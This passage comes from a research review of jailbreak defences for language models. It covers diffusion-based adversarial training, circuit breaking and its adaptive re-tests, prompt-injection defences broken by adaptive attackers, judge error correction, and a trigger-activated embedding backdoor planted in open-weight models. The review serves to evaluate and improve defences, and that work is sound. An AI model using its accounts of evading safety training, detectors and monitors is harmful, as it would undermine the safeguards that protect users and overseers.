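R_real is the average worst-case loss over the prompts that lead to harmful answers in real text, and R_generated is the same average over the generator's prompts. The loss must lie between −M and M. Here ε is the generator's average error, measured as total variation distance, and not the perturbation radius. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

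With M = 10 and ε = 0.05, the average losses on generated and real prompts can differ by at most 2 × 10 × 0.05 = 1. If training lowered the average on generated prompts to −4, the average on real prompts would be between −5 and −3.

An error of 0.05 is a demanding requirement, and Hu and colleagues never measure the generator's actual error. If 40% of generated prompts were clumsily worded, compared with 5% of real ones, that difference alone would make ε at least 0.35 and raise the bound to 7. Like DAT, the earlier analysis of diffusion models as prompt generators assumed that they model prompts accurately, according to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026).

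The filter causes a bigger problem, because the proof covers everything the generator writes, but DAT trains on only the most effective 1.6%. Even if the generator were perfect, selecting the top 1.6% of its output would produce a distribution at a distance of 1 − 0.016 = 0.984 from the real one, unless many prompts tied for the highest score. The bound would then be 19.7, which guarantees almost nothing, because two losses between −10 and 10 can't differ by more than 20 anyway.

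The experiments don't clearly meet the condition on M either, because CAT's away term has no lower limit without the cut-offs, which Hu and colleagues removed. The theorem is a reason to think that better generators could help, but it doesn't explain DAT's results.

### The comparison with other methods

The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and five attacks. GCG and PAIR were also used in earlier experiments. Best-of-N tries many randomly altered copies of a request, the direct attack samples many answers to the unaltered request, and Inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model. An attack succeeded if StrongREJECT's judge scored any answer above 0.5.

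The table gives the results in per cent. The MixAT version shown also trains on GCG suffixes. Circuit breaking is a defence that disrupts the hidden states behind harmful answers. A higher XSTest score means fewer needless refusals.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | At least one attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
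| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Circuit breaking | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
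| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

At least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests to the DAT version of Llama and 18% of requests to the DAT version of Qwen. For MixAT, the next best method, the rates were 77% and 75%.

DAT affected usefulness about as much as the other adversarial training methods did. Llama's MMLU score was 63.8% before training and 63.9% after. Qwen's fell from 78.9% to 77.3%, and its score on a set of easier science questions fell from 86.2% to 81.6%, a drop that CAT and MixAT did not cause. Both models also refused harmless requests more often. Circuit breaking looks best on XSTest, but Hu and colleagues point out that its training data included XSTest prompts.

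The XSTest scores are not comparable with those in other papers. The undefended Llama-3-8B scored 66.0% here, but 98.0% in *MIXAT*.

Hu and colleagues did not test any of these models on past-tense or translated requests, so their experiments do not show whether DAT fixes the failures that motivated it.

### What the prompts and the perturbations each contribute

Another version of Llama-3-8B was trained on the diffusion model's prompts without any perturbations. Comparing DAT with this version and with CAT, which uses perturbations but not the new prompts, shows what each part of DAT contributes.

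| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations only (CAT) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 53.6% |
| Both (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 46.4% |

The new prompts account for the gain against Inpainting, and the perturbations account for the gains against Best-of-N and most of the gain against GCG. Adding perturbations to the new prompts did not improve protection against Inpainting and seems to have made needless refusals more common. The combination did better than either part alone only against PAIR, by five requests out of 100, which could be chance.

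MixAT's developers tested whether perturbing the new prompts works better than keeping prompts and perturbations in separate examples, but Hu and colleagues did not. A model trained on unperturbed diffusion prompts and perturbed original requests might have done as well as DAT.

They did vary the number of prompts. With one prompt per behaviour, Inpainting succeeded on 54% of requests, and with 16 it succeeded on 22%. They take this as support for their theorem, since more samples represent the distribution of prompts better. But the test measured only Inpainting, and a model will probably get better at refusing one generator's prompts simply by seeing more of them. The main comparison gives 32% for DAT with 16 prompts, so runs that should be much the same can differ by ten points.

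When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts for each behaviour instead of the 16 most effective, Inpainting succeeded on 61% of requests, more often than after training on a single effective prompt. They conclude that training prompts must be data-specific. However, the filter measures how well a prompt works on the model being trained, not how natural it is or how well it transfers, so the result is better evidence for training on effective attacks than for training on realistic ones.

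### The same generator in training and in the test

Inpainting, the attack on which DAT's results differ from those of the other methods, generates its prompts in the same way that DAT's training data was generated. The DAT models were trained on 1,600 such prompts, and the models they were compared with were trained on none.

If the Inpainting attack is excluded, DAT has no clear advantage over the best alternative. On Llama, the other four attacks had an average success rate of 4.5% against DAT, 4.25% against CAT and 2.5% against MixAT. On Qwen, the average was 2.0% against DAT, 8.5% against CAT and 1.75% against MixAT. DAT's lead over CAT on Qwen may be partly due to its longer search for perturbations during training, which took 40 steps rather than CAT's 20.

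The "at least one attack" column has the same problem, because Inpainting accounts for nearly all the successes against CAT, LAT and MixAT. The corresponding figures in *MIXAT* are very different. That paper's attacks included persuasive paraphrases, which MixAT trains on, but no diffusion prompts. Both papers tested publicly released versions of Llama-3-8B trained with LAT and MixAT.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | At least one attack, *MIXAT* | At least one attack, Hu and colleagues |
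|---|---|---|
| CAT | 82.5% | 88% |
| LAT | 40% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 15% | 77% |

In each paper, the new method did best on a set of attacks that included the kind it had trained on. The two papers also used different requests, and the *MIXAT* figures come from only 40. DAT has no published result against persuasive paraphrases, so we can't tell from these two papers whether it is better than MixAT overall.

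A simple explanation for MixAT's failure against Inpainting is that it was not trained on prompts from this generator. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that it fails because it trains on model-specific attacks such as GCG. But about half of MixAT's training prompts are paraphrases in ordinary language, which are closer to what Hu and colleagues define as data-specific prompts.

The other defences look worse partly because Inpainting had 1,024 prompts to try for each request, while PAIR had 20 steps. But the number of attempts can't fully explain the result, because Best-of-N and the direct attack had 1,000 tries each and almost never succeeded against CAT, LAT or MixAT. The diffusion prompts evidently exploit a weakness that those defences don't fix.

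The Inpainting result is still useful because the test requests came from a different collection than the training requests, although the two overlap somewhat, so the models had learned more than a list of prompts to refuse. The attack is also realistic, since it produces text and doesn't need access to the target's weights. Prompts made for Llama-3-8B worked on five other models more often than GCG suffixes or Best-of-N prompts did.

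A fairer test would use an attacker that none of the models had trained against. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained a new attacker from scratch against each defended model, using 15 harmful behaviours, and scored it on 85 others. The retrained generator in the *AdvPrompter* experiment served a similar purpose, and it recovered a good part of the attack success that had looked impossible in the first test.

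## What happened when defences were tested again by adaptive attackers

A defence's developers are usually the first to test it, often with attacks older than the defence. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and tunes the attack against it. When other researchers attacked published defences this way, success rates often rose from near zero to above 90%. The clearest case is circuit breaking, a training method that seemed to withstand embedding attacks until other groups attacked it again, first through the model's input embeddings and then with text. The re-tests did not cover continuous or latent adversarial training, and some of their success rates depend heavily on the judge.

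### How circuit breaking works

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, set out to interrupt a model while it is writing a harmful answer, rather than teach it to refuse the request. Their training uses harmful answers and ordinary conversations, and compares the model with a frozen copy of the original:

minimise over θ: a · ReLU( cos(h, h₀) ) + b · ‖h − h₀‖

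Here h₀ is a hidden state in the original model, and h is the corresponding one in the model being trained. The first term applies to harmful text. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so pushing the vectors past a right angle does not lower the term further. If h₀ is (3, 4), for example, an h of (4, −3) brings the term to zero. The second term applies to harmless text and keeps its hidden states where they were. During training, the weight a falls to half its initial value and b rises from zero to the same level.

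A model trained this way tends to produce nonsense once it starts to write something harmful. Zou and colleagues included no attacks in the training, because they expected the hidden states behind a harmful answer to be similar whichever attack produced it. The table gives some of the attack success rates they reported, scored by HarmBench's judge.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, circuit breaking | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, circuit breaking |
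|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Altered input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

The models became only slightly less useful. Their MT-bench scores fell by less than 0.1 points out of 10. Mistral refused 3.4% of harmless conversations, up from 2.0%, and Llama refused 6.2%, up from 2.2%.

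One weakness is that neither term of the loss includes the probability of the harmful answer. *Training with Honeypots* (2026), which describes a newer method built on circuit breaking, warns that a model could learn to shift its hidden states without becoming much less likely to write the harmful text.

### A better-tuned embedding attack

The last row of the table is the surprising one, because the attack on input embeddings had no limit on the size of its perturbations. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected that the attack had been too weak. They found that its results depended strongly on how it was tuned, so they changed the optimisation method and the starting point. They then let the attack produce 20 answers to each request and counted a request as a success if any answer succeeded. They kept the original code and judge.

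| Version of the embedding attack | Mistral-7B, circuit breaking | Llama-3-8B, circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better tuned | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Better tuned, any of 20 answers | 100% | 100% |

The first change matters more because it raised the success rate several times over without giving the attacker extra attempts. When more than half of requests succeed on a single answer, a rate near 100% over 20 answers is not surprising.

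Schwinn and Geisler use the unbounded attack as a sanity check on the evaluation. In image classification, an attacker who may change every pixel by any amount can always get the wrong label, for example by replacing the whole picture. If such an attacker usually fails in a test, that suggests a fault in the search for attacks. They concede that this reasoning may not carry over fully to language models, but it is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that a single added vector can make a model output a chosen string of 150 random characters.

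For the same reason, the 100% success rate is only limited evidence about circuit breaking. As in *Soft Prompt Threats*, the attack also succeeded on every request to the ordinary versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. A test that every model fails can't show whether one is safer than another, and it shows little about attacks written as text. But the result does show that the original figures of 15.7% and 9.6% were low more because the attack was weak than because the defence was strong.

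### How harmful the answers were

The 100% success rate also depends on HarmBench's judge. Schwinn and Geisler checked 40 of its verdicts by reading the answers, and found one error among 20 successes and three among 20 failures. They conclude that the judge probably did not overstate the success rate. However, one error in 20 is compatible with a true error rate of about 20% among the successes, and circuit breaking is designed to produce nonsense, which can be difficult to judge.

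In an independent test, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, attacked the input embeddings of Llama-3-8B with and without circuit breaking. They used six configurations of a similar attack and kept the most harmful result for each of 41 requests. With circuit breaking, the attack succeeded on 90% of requests according to HarmBench's judge and 29% according to StrongREJECT's, compared with 100% and 90% for the original model. Simko and colleagues think that HarmBench's judge often relies on the first words of an answer, even when the rest is incoherent.

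Under the stricter judge, circuit breaking reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 29%. This is a real benefit, but much smaller than Zou and colleagues' test suggested. The two re-tests used different attacks, so their results of 29% and 100% are not directly comparable.

The results also varied with the attack's configuration. One configuration succeeded on 2% of requests against circuit breaking and 20% against RepBend, a related defence, as scored by StrongREJECT's judge. Another succeeded on 12% against circuit breaking and 2% against RepBend, so which defence looked stronger depended on the configuration. No single configuration exceeded 12% against circuit breaking, but the six together succeeded on 29% of requests.

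### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences with four kinds of attack: gradient-based attacks, attacks by a language model trained through reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the most promising prompts, and attacks by people. The human attacks came from an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best.

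Only two of the defences, circuit breaking and RPO, address jailbreaks. The other ten address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the model processes for someone else. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| Defence | Approach | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request | above 95% |
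| RPO | Adds an optimised protective text to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit breaking | Diverts harmful hidden states | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injected instructions | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | about 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
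| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The rate for MetaSecAlign, for example, had been 2% on a fixed set of attacks.

The result for circuit breaking matters more in practice than the 100% success rate of embedding attacks, because the final prompts were ordinary text. Earlier text attacks had succeeded much less often. In Simko and colleagues' test, a strong version of GCG succeeded on 13.75% of 80 requests according to HarmBench's judge and 3.75% according to StrongREJECT's. Nasr and colleagues' attacker had more help, because it learned from many attempts and used the probability that the model would write the target answer. Anyone who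 downloads the model can see those probabilities, but users of a commercial chatbot can't. HarmBench's judge also guided the attack, so the attacker could have learned to fool the judge, and the researchers therefore checked the successes by hand.

A fixed attack can be misleading if it fails even without a defence. In one prompt injection benchmark, a standard attack never succeeded against an unprotected GPT-5 Mini, so any defence would have appeared perfect. The evolutionary search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence. Even the most effective defence, Spotlighting, only reduced this to 47%, and with Protect AI the rate was 81%.

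### People and automated search

The human participants and the search had 29 combinations of task, model and defence in common. For each one, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per combination.

This comparison favours the participants, because up to several hundred people worked on a scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in about 75% of them, and the search beat the other two. Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would help the search considerably. The comparison suggests that a large group of people found attacks that one run of the search missed. All 29 scenarios involved prompt injection, so the result may not hold for jailbreaks.

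The competition also shows that success rates per submission can be misleading. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. PromptGuard is a detector and is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. The participants in the two conditions may have differed in skill or effort.

### Attacks inside the training loop

Nasr and colleagues believe that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise. They think only adversarial training that optimises the attacks inside the training loop has brought meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. Their evidence comes from image classifiers. They class circuit breaking as training on fixed attacks, but it is an odd example because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers instead.

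CAT, LAT and MixAT all search for new perturbations as the model changes, so they meet this condition. But none of the twelve defences used continuous embedding attacks in training, and none was a detector that reads hidden states. Nasr and colleagues' results therefore don't show how well either kind of defence would resist the same attackers. The restriction to known kinds of attack agrees with earlier results, in which CAT remained vulnerable to persuasive rewording and DAT's lead came from an attack that resembled its training data.

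Simko and colleagues added an attack to the training loop of a method related to circuit breaking. They inserted a small network at a random layer, trained it to make the model write harmful answers, and retrained it periodically as the model changed. Like CAVGAN's generator, this network alters hidden states, but its training depends on the model's actual answers. The embedding attack's success rate fell from 12.2% to 4.9% (from five of 41 requests to two) when scored by StrongREJECT's judge, but rose from 65.9% to 75.6% when scored by HarmBench's. This is too little evidence to tell whether the extra network helped.

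Detectors that read hidden states also need adaptive tests. Zou and colleagues trained probes that monitor the model's hidden states as it generates an answer and stop the answer if they detect harm. The original embedding attack on Mistral succeeded slightly less often against the better probe (13.0%) than against circuit breaking (15.7%). But Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker did not know about the probe or optimise against it. CAVGAN's discriminator has faced only fixed templates, which are an even easier test.

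### Text attacks on Anthropic's models in 2026

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is a more recent red-team study of three Anthropic models. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence first released it in June 2026 and later extended it. The study used 7,826 harmful requests, and the attacker could see only the text of the models' answers. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five language models from different companies classified the answer as harmful.

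In the table, tree search means an attacking model keeps revising the prompts that come closest to success. Persuasion means rewording a request once, without feedback. Fixed disguises include encodings and standard templates.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Success of persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Success of fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
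| Attempts that received any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Attacks that responded to the model's refusals did far better than fixed ones, as in Nasr and colleagues' experiments. Franco's rates are much lower than theirs, but are better read as a minimum than as proof that these models are more robust. The tree search adapts to individual refusals, but nobody tuned it to the models' safeguards, and no human attackers took part. Nasr and colleagues also let their attacker learn across many sessions.

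The results depend more on the choice of judge than on chance. With a sample this large, the margin of error on the 8.5% is about 0.6 points, if the requests are treated as independent. But the strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the apparent successes, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. If one judge's verdict were enough to count an answer as harmful, Opus 4.8 would be the easiest model to attack, at 10.4% against 9.9% for Fable 5.1. If all five judges had to agree, the rates would be 1.4% for Opus 4.8 and 4.1% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the most robust under every rule.

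Franco attributes much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search to its giving no answer more often, because the gap almost disappears when only answered attempts are counted. But an attacker who gets no answer has failed, so the lower overall rate of successful attacks is a real advantage. It would be a bad tradeoff only if Fable 5 also left many harmless requests unanswered, which the study did not measure. The study also does not establish whether the model or an outside safeguard caused the missing answers.

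The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is less certain because the study used a different attacking model for the later round. A stronger attacker could explain part of the apparent decline in robustness.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (October 2026) later tested seven models, but without white-box attacks. Of its five kinds of attack, disguised requests succeeded most often, at 62.3%, although only a small part of those answers counted as fully harmful. Fixed disguises had almost never worked in Franco's study, so an attack that fails on one company's models may still work on others. The choice of judge again changed the result. Llama-3.1-8B appeared the most vulnerable under a rule-based judge, but Mistral-7B did under one that assessed the content.

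### Access, budget and adaptation in a joint test

In a joint test, a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it. The blue team should finalise its defence first, and the red team should then have time to study it and design a new attack. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, recommends testing with two sets of attacks. Attacks that the defence was not trained on show whether its protection generalises, and attacks designed after the defence show whether it has merely moved the weakness elsewhere.

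The report should state what the attackers could access, and give results for altered embeddings separately from results for text. If the system includes a detector, the report should also say whether the attackers knew about it and could see its score.

The number of attacks tried can reverse a test's conclusion. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested ways of stopping a model from revealing secrets in its instructions. After 250 attacks on each defence, none had failed completely. In longer tests, each of the five individual defences that relied on a model failed after between about 390 and 2,770 attacks. The attacks made almost no progress before each sudden failure, so a short test would have given little warning. Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for such testing, but the point about short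 tests doesn't depend on its product.

In the same study, a filter that blocked exact pieces of the secret instructions let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. But the scoring also looked for exact matches, so the filter blocked almost everything that could have counted as a leak. The judge in a joint test should therefore be independent of the defence.

### Small samples and repeated attempts

A result of zero successes is weaker than it looks when there are few requests. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent requests is

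(1 − p)ⁿ

For 40 requests, this chance falls to 5% when p is 7.2%:

(1 − 0.072)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05

An attack that fails on all 40 test requests could still have a true success rate as high as about 7%. Several results for continuous adversarial training have this uncertainty, including the zero success rates for attacks on Phi-3 trained with CAPO. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 requests without a success.

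The sample can also be smaller than it seems. *False Floors* (2026) reports no successful attacks in 130 trials of each of several defences. Only 10 trials remained informative after they were matched more closely with undefended ones, and the upper limit on the success rate was then 30.8%. That limit uses a slightly stricter convention, under which 40 requests with no successes would give 8.8%.

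Repeated attempts have the opposite effect, as with the cumulative success rates in *Soft Prompt Threats*. With a 5% chance per independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

The 64% figure assumes that every request is equally vulnerable. If instead 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average success rate per attempt is still 5%, but 20 attempts also succeed on only 5% of requests. In practice, repeating the same attack unchanged should give a result between 5% and 64%. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than 64%.

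A joint test should measure how success grows with the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 to answer 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, no attempt succeeded according to their StrongREJECT-style judge. With 100 answers per request, at least one succeeded for half of the requests, or for about 42% according to an informal reading. An attack should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts, because otherwise its apparent success may come from repetition alone.

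The number and arrangement of attempts can also change which attack looks best. In the same study, one attack on Vicuna led another by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 points when the researchers allowed each attack up to five answers and reduced the number of separate searches.

### Correcting for judge errors

Testers should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, including the answers it counted as harmless. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared HarmBench's judge with human labels on 596 answers. Of the answers the judge flagged, 83.5% were harmful (its precision), and it caught 97.4% of the harmful answers (its recall). Three general-purpose language models had recall between 6% and 65%.

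Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. This works only when harmful answers are about as common as they were in the sample used to measure precision. Gao's figures imply that about 270 of the 596 answers were harmful and that the judge wrongly flagged 52 of the other 326, or 16%. Suppose that a good defence lets only 3% of attacks succeed. With the same error rates, the judge would report

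0.974 × 3% + 0.16 × 97% ≈ 18%

Multiplying by 0.835 gives 15%, five times the true rate. A better correction uses the recall r and the false-positive rate f, which is the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this gives (0.184 − 0.16) / (0.974 − 0.16), or 3%. The judge's false-positive rate may be lower for a well-defended model, because most of its answers are plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Testers therefore have to measure the judge's errors on answers from the attack and defence being tested.

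Those errors can be severe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports human labels for 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged as harmful during attacks on four models. People apparently considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance.

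These results may not apply to all answers, because the study left out everything that StrongREJECT's judge had considered harmless, including most plain refusals. The remaining answers were unusually difficult to judge, but they determine an attack's success rate. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks and the lowest after correction for false positives. Requiring several judges to agree did not reliably prevent errors, because the judges often made the same mistakes.

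### Counting lost harmless answers

A defence also has to be judged by how much harmless work it prevents. In Nasr and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard was the most effective detector against the search attack, reducing its success from 100% to 71%. But it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 74% to 39%.

Attack success and refusals of harmless requests must be measured at the same settings, because a stricter threshold usually blocks more attacks and more harmless requests. When Zou and colleagues compared probes with circuit breaking, they adjusted the probes until both defences refused about the same share of harmless conversations (3.6% and 3.4% on Mistral, and 6.2% for both on Llama). At these refusal rates, circuit breaking had the lower average attack success rate on both models, although the attackers had not adapted to either defence.

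## Who gains when attack and defence are published together

Attackers and defenders gain different things from a paper that describes both an attack and a defence. Attacks on a model's inner vectors are mainly useful to people who run their own copy of the model. They can leave out or undo most defences, but they could usually get harmful answers from their copy without such a paper. Publishing an attack is riskier when it works through ordinary text, or when someone can hide it in a model and pass the model on. For models with dangerous skills, releasing the weights matters more than publishing an attack.

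### What each side can use

| Result | Who can use it | What ends its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on input embeddings or hidden states | Anyone with the weights | Nothing, for copies that people already have |
| Jailbreak prompts in ordinary text | Anyone who can send the model text | On a hosted service, retraining or a filter |
| Detector such as CAVGAN's discriminator | Whoever runs the service | Running the model without it |
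| Adversarially trained weights | Anyone who downloads them | Further training, or very large changes to the vectors |
| Training data without dangerous material | The developer, before release | Training on the missing material |

CAVGAN's attack and defence apply to different situations. An attacker runs the generator on a private copy of the model and can leave the discriminator out. A company that runs the discriminator mostly serves users who can only send text. Li and colleagues start from the principle that attack can guide defence, but for a defender the generator is useful only as a source of training examples.

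Developers of closed models probably gain the most. They can use published vector attacks to train their own models and detectors, while outsiders can't use the same attacks against them. Developers of open-weight models can harden the weights before release, which helps a business that builds a chatbot on those weights and wants to stop its users from jailbreaking it. Hardening does much less against someone who downloads the weights to misuse them, because that person can fine-tune the model again.

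### The case for publishing

One argument is that defenders need strong attacks to find out whether their defences work. Nasr and colleagues assume, as is usual in computer security, that an attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. By that standard, a defence that works only while its design stays secret is not secure. They broke published defences by carefully applying existing ideas, so other people could have done the same. Withholding the attacks would therefore have given users little extra protection and left them with false confidence in the defences.

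These re-tests are better evidence for publishing defences and general methods than for publishing finished attack tools. Schwinn and Geisler could re-test circuit breaking because they had its developers' code, but they had to tune the attack themselves. An adaptive attack has to fit the defence it is testing, so a ready-made generator trained against an undefended model would have helped them less.

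The other argument is that one more paper on perturbing embeddings changes little for attackers who have the weights, because they can already remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning. In Schwinn and colleagues' comparison, an embedding attack succeeded about as often as fine-tuning, and its main advantage was speed.

That reasoning doesn't apply to attacks that work through text. The diffusion model in DAT generates ordinary prompts, and prompts made for one model often worked on others. Hu and colleagues present DAT as a defence, but its generator could be more useful than CAVGAN's for attacking a chatbot whose weights are secret. The chatbot's developer can at least respond by retraining the model or adding a filter.

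### The case for restraint

Once trained, a generator can repeat an attack with little computation. Nasr and colleagues deliberately disregard how much computation an attack needs, and would not consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. The amount of computation still matters for actual misuse because it affects how many people will try.

CAVGAN's generator saves an attacker very little work. The attack in *Soft Prompt Threats* needs no trained generator and takes little more than a second per request, and SCAV's simple formula did about as well as CAVGAN's generator. A published generator might also be useless against the next model.

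Attacks that spread with the model are a stronger reason for restraint. Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024), in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, studied what could happen if someone altered an open-weight model and uploaded the copy for others to use. The attack hides an optimised vector in the copy, and a particular piece of text in the prompt triggers it. This removes the main limit on embedding attacks, which is that nobody can type the vectors, so only the person who alters the copy needs access to the weights.

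With the trigger present, Vicuna-7B refused only 4 of 100 harmful requests, though the refusal count is a poor measure of how useful the other 96 answers were. Another version of the attack made Vicuna-7B reply to 999 of 1,000 ordinary prompts with a sentence the attacker chose. This version is more worrying because it could harm people who never meant to misuse the model.

Yang and colleagues found that the altered models scored exactly the same as the originals on a standard language benchmark when the trigger was absent, so ordinary testing would not reveal the change. The embedding table is part of the model's weights, although they describe the weights as unchanged, so comparing the file with the developer's official release would expose the alteration in an otherwise identical copy. The comparison would not help with a compressed or fine-tuned version, which differs from the original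 anyway. Such versions are popular. In March 2024, the official 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had about 1.4 million downloads, and a single user's compressed version had about 248,000.

Fine-tuning can also plant backdoors, so the danger is not entirely new. But this attack needs little computing power and very few examples, and it does not make the model worse at other tasks. The argument that attackers could already do the same thing is therefore weaker here than for jailbreaking one's own copy of a model.

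The other reason for restraint is that nobody can recall weights after release. When researchers find a fault in ordinary software, they usually tell the supplier first and publish after a fix is available. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version, but an attacker can keep the old one. This is a good reason to be careful about releasing weights, but a weaker reason to delay a paper about weights that are already public, because waiting doesn't make the existing copies safer.

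### What the researchers released

Li and colleagues give two different accounts of how to get CAVGAN's code. Their ethics statement offers the code and data on request, which would let them check who was asking, but a footnote on the first page links to a public repository. If the code is public, the request procedure doesn't limit who can get it.

They also say they told the providers of the tested models about their findings. That might improve later models, but it can't protect copies of Qwen, Llama and Mistral that people already have. They justify openness partly by saying that they also present effective countermeasures, but their own countermeasure does not work against someone who runs the generator on a private copy.

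Yang and colleagues decided not to publish their optimised embeddings, to prevent misuse. But they promise the code in a footnote and set out the procedure in the appendix. Because the attack takes little compute, withholding the embeddings stops only people who can't run the code to produce their own.

The same paper proposes a protective use for the technique, a "copyright token" that writers could place around their text to make a model ignore it. In a test with 20 examples, Mistral and Llama 2 both answered every question correctly, but Llama 2 used the protected text in five cases, while Mistral never did. Even if the token worked perfectly, a company that runs a model and wanted to use the text could leave out the token's vector, just as it could leave out CAVGAN's detector.

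Hu and colleagues released their code and their hardened models. The models carry little risk because they are harder to jailbreak than the originals, which remain available. Other researchers can also use them to check the results, as Hu and colleagues did with earlier hardened models. The code is more sensitive if it includes the step that generates jailbreak prompts.

Nasr and colleagues printed examples of prompts that had defeated particular defences. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have to defend their own models against such attacks. A few examples help readers understand why a defence failed, and a developer can easily block those prompts. A large collection of prompts that work on many models would be more useful to attackers.

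These cases suggest a more consistent approach to publication than the four papers take as a group. Researchers could publish methods, results and hardened models openly, and share trained generators, optimised vectors and large prompt collections only with people who need them for testing. Defenders would lose little, because they have to adapt attacks to their own systems anyway. Withholding this material would offer real protection only if it were hard to recreate with the public code.

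### Removing dangerous material from training

Safety training can fail because the model still has the ability it has learned not to use. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from acquiring it. If this works, a perturbation that overcomes refusal reveals much less.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it announced in October 2026. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during this later training. It traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for completing tasks successfully. For the public release, Moonshot removed the security material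 from both and kept the general coding tasks.

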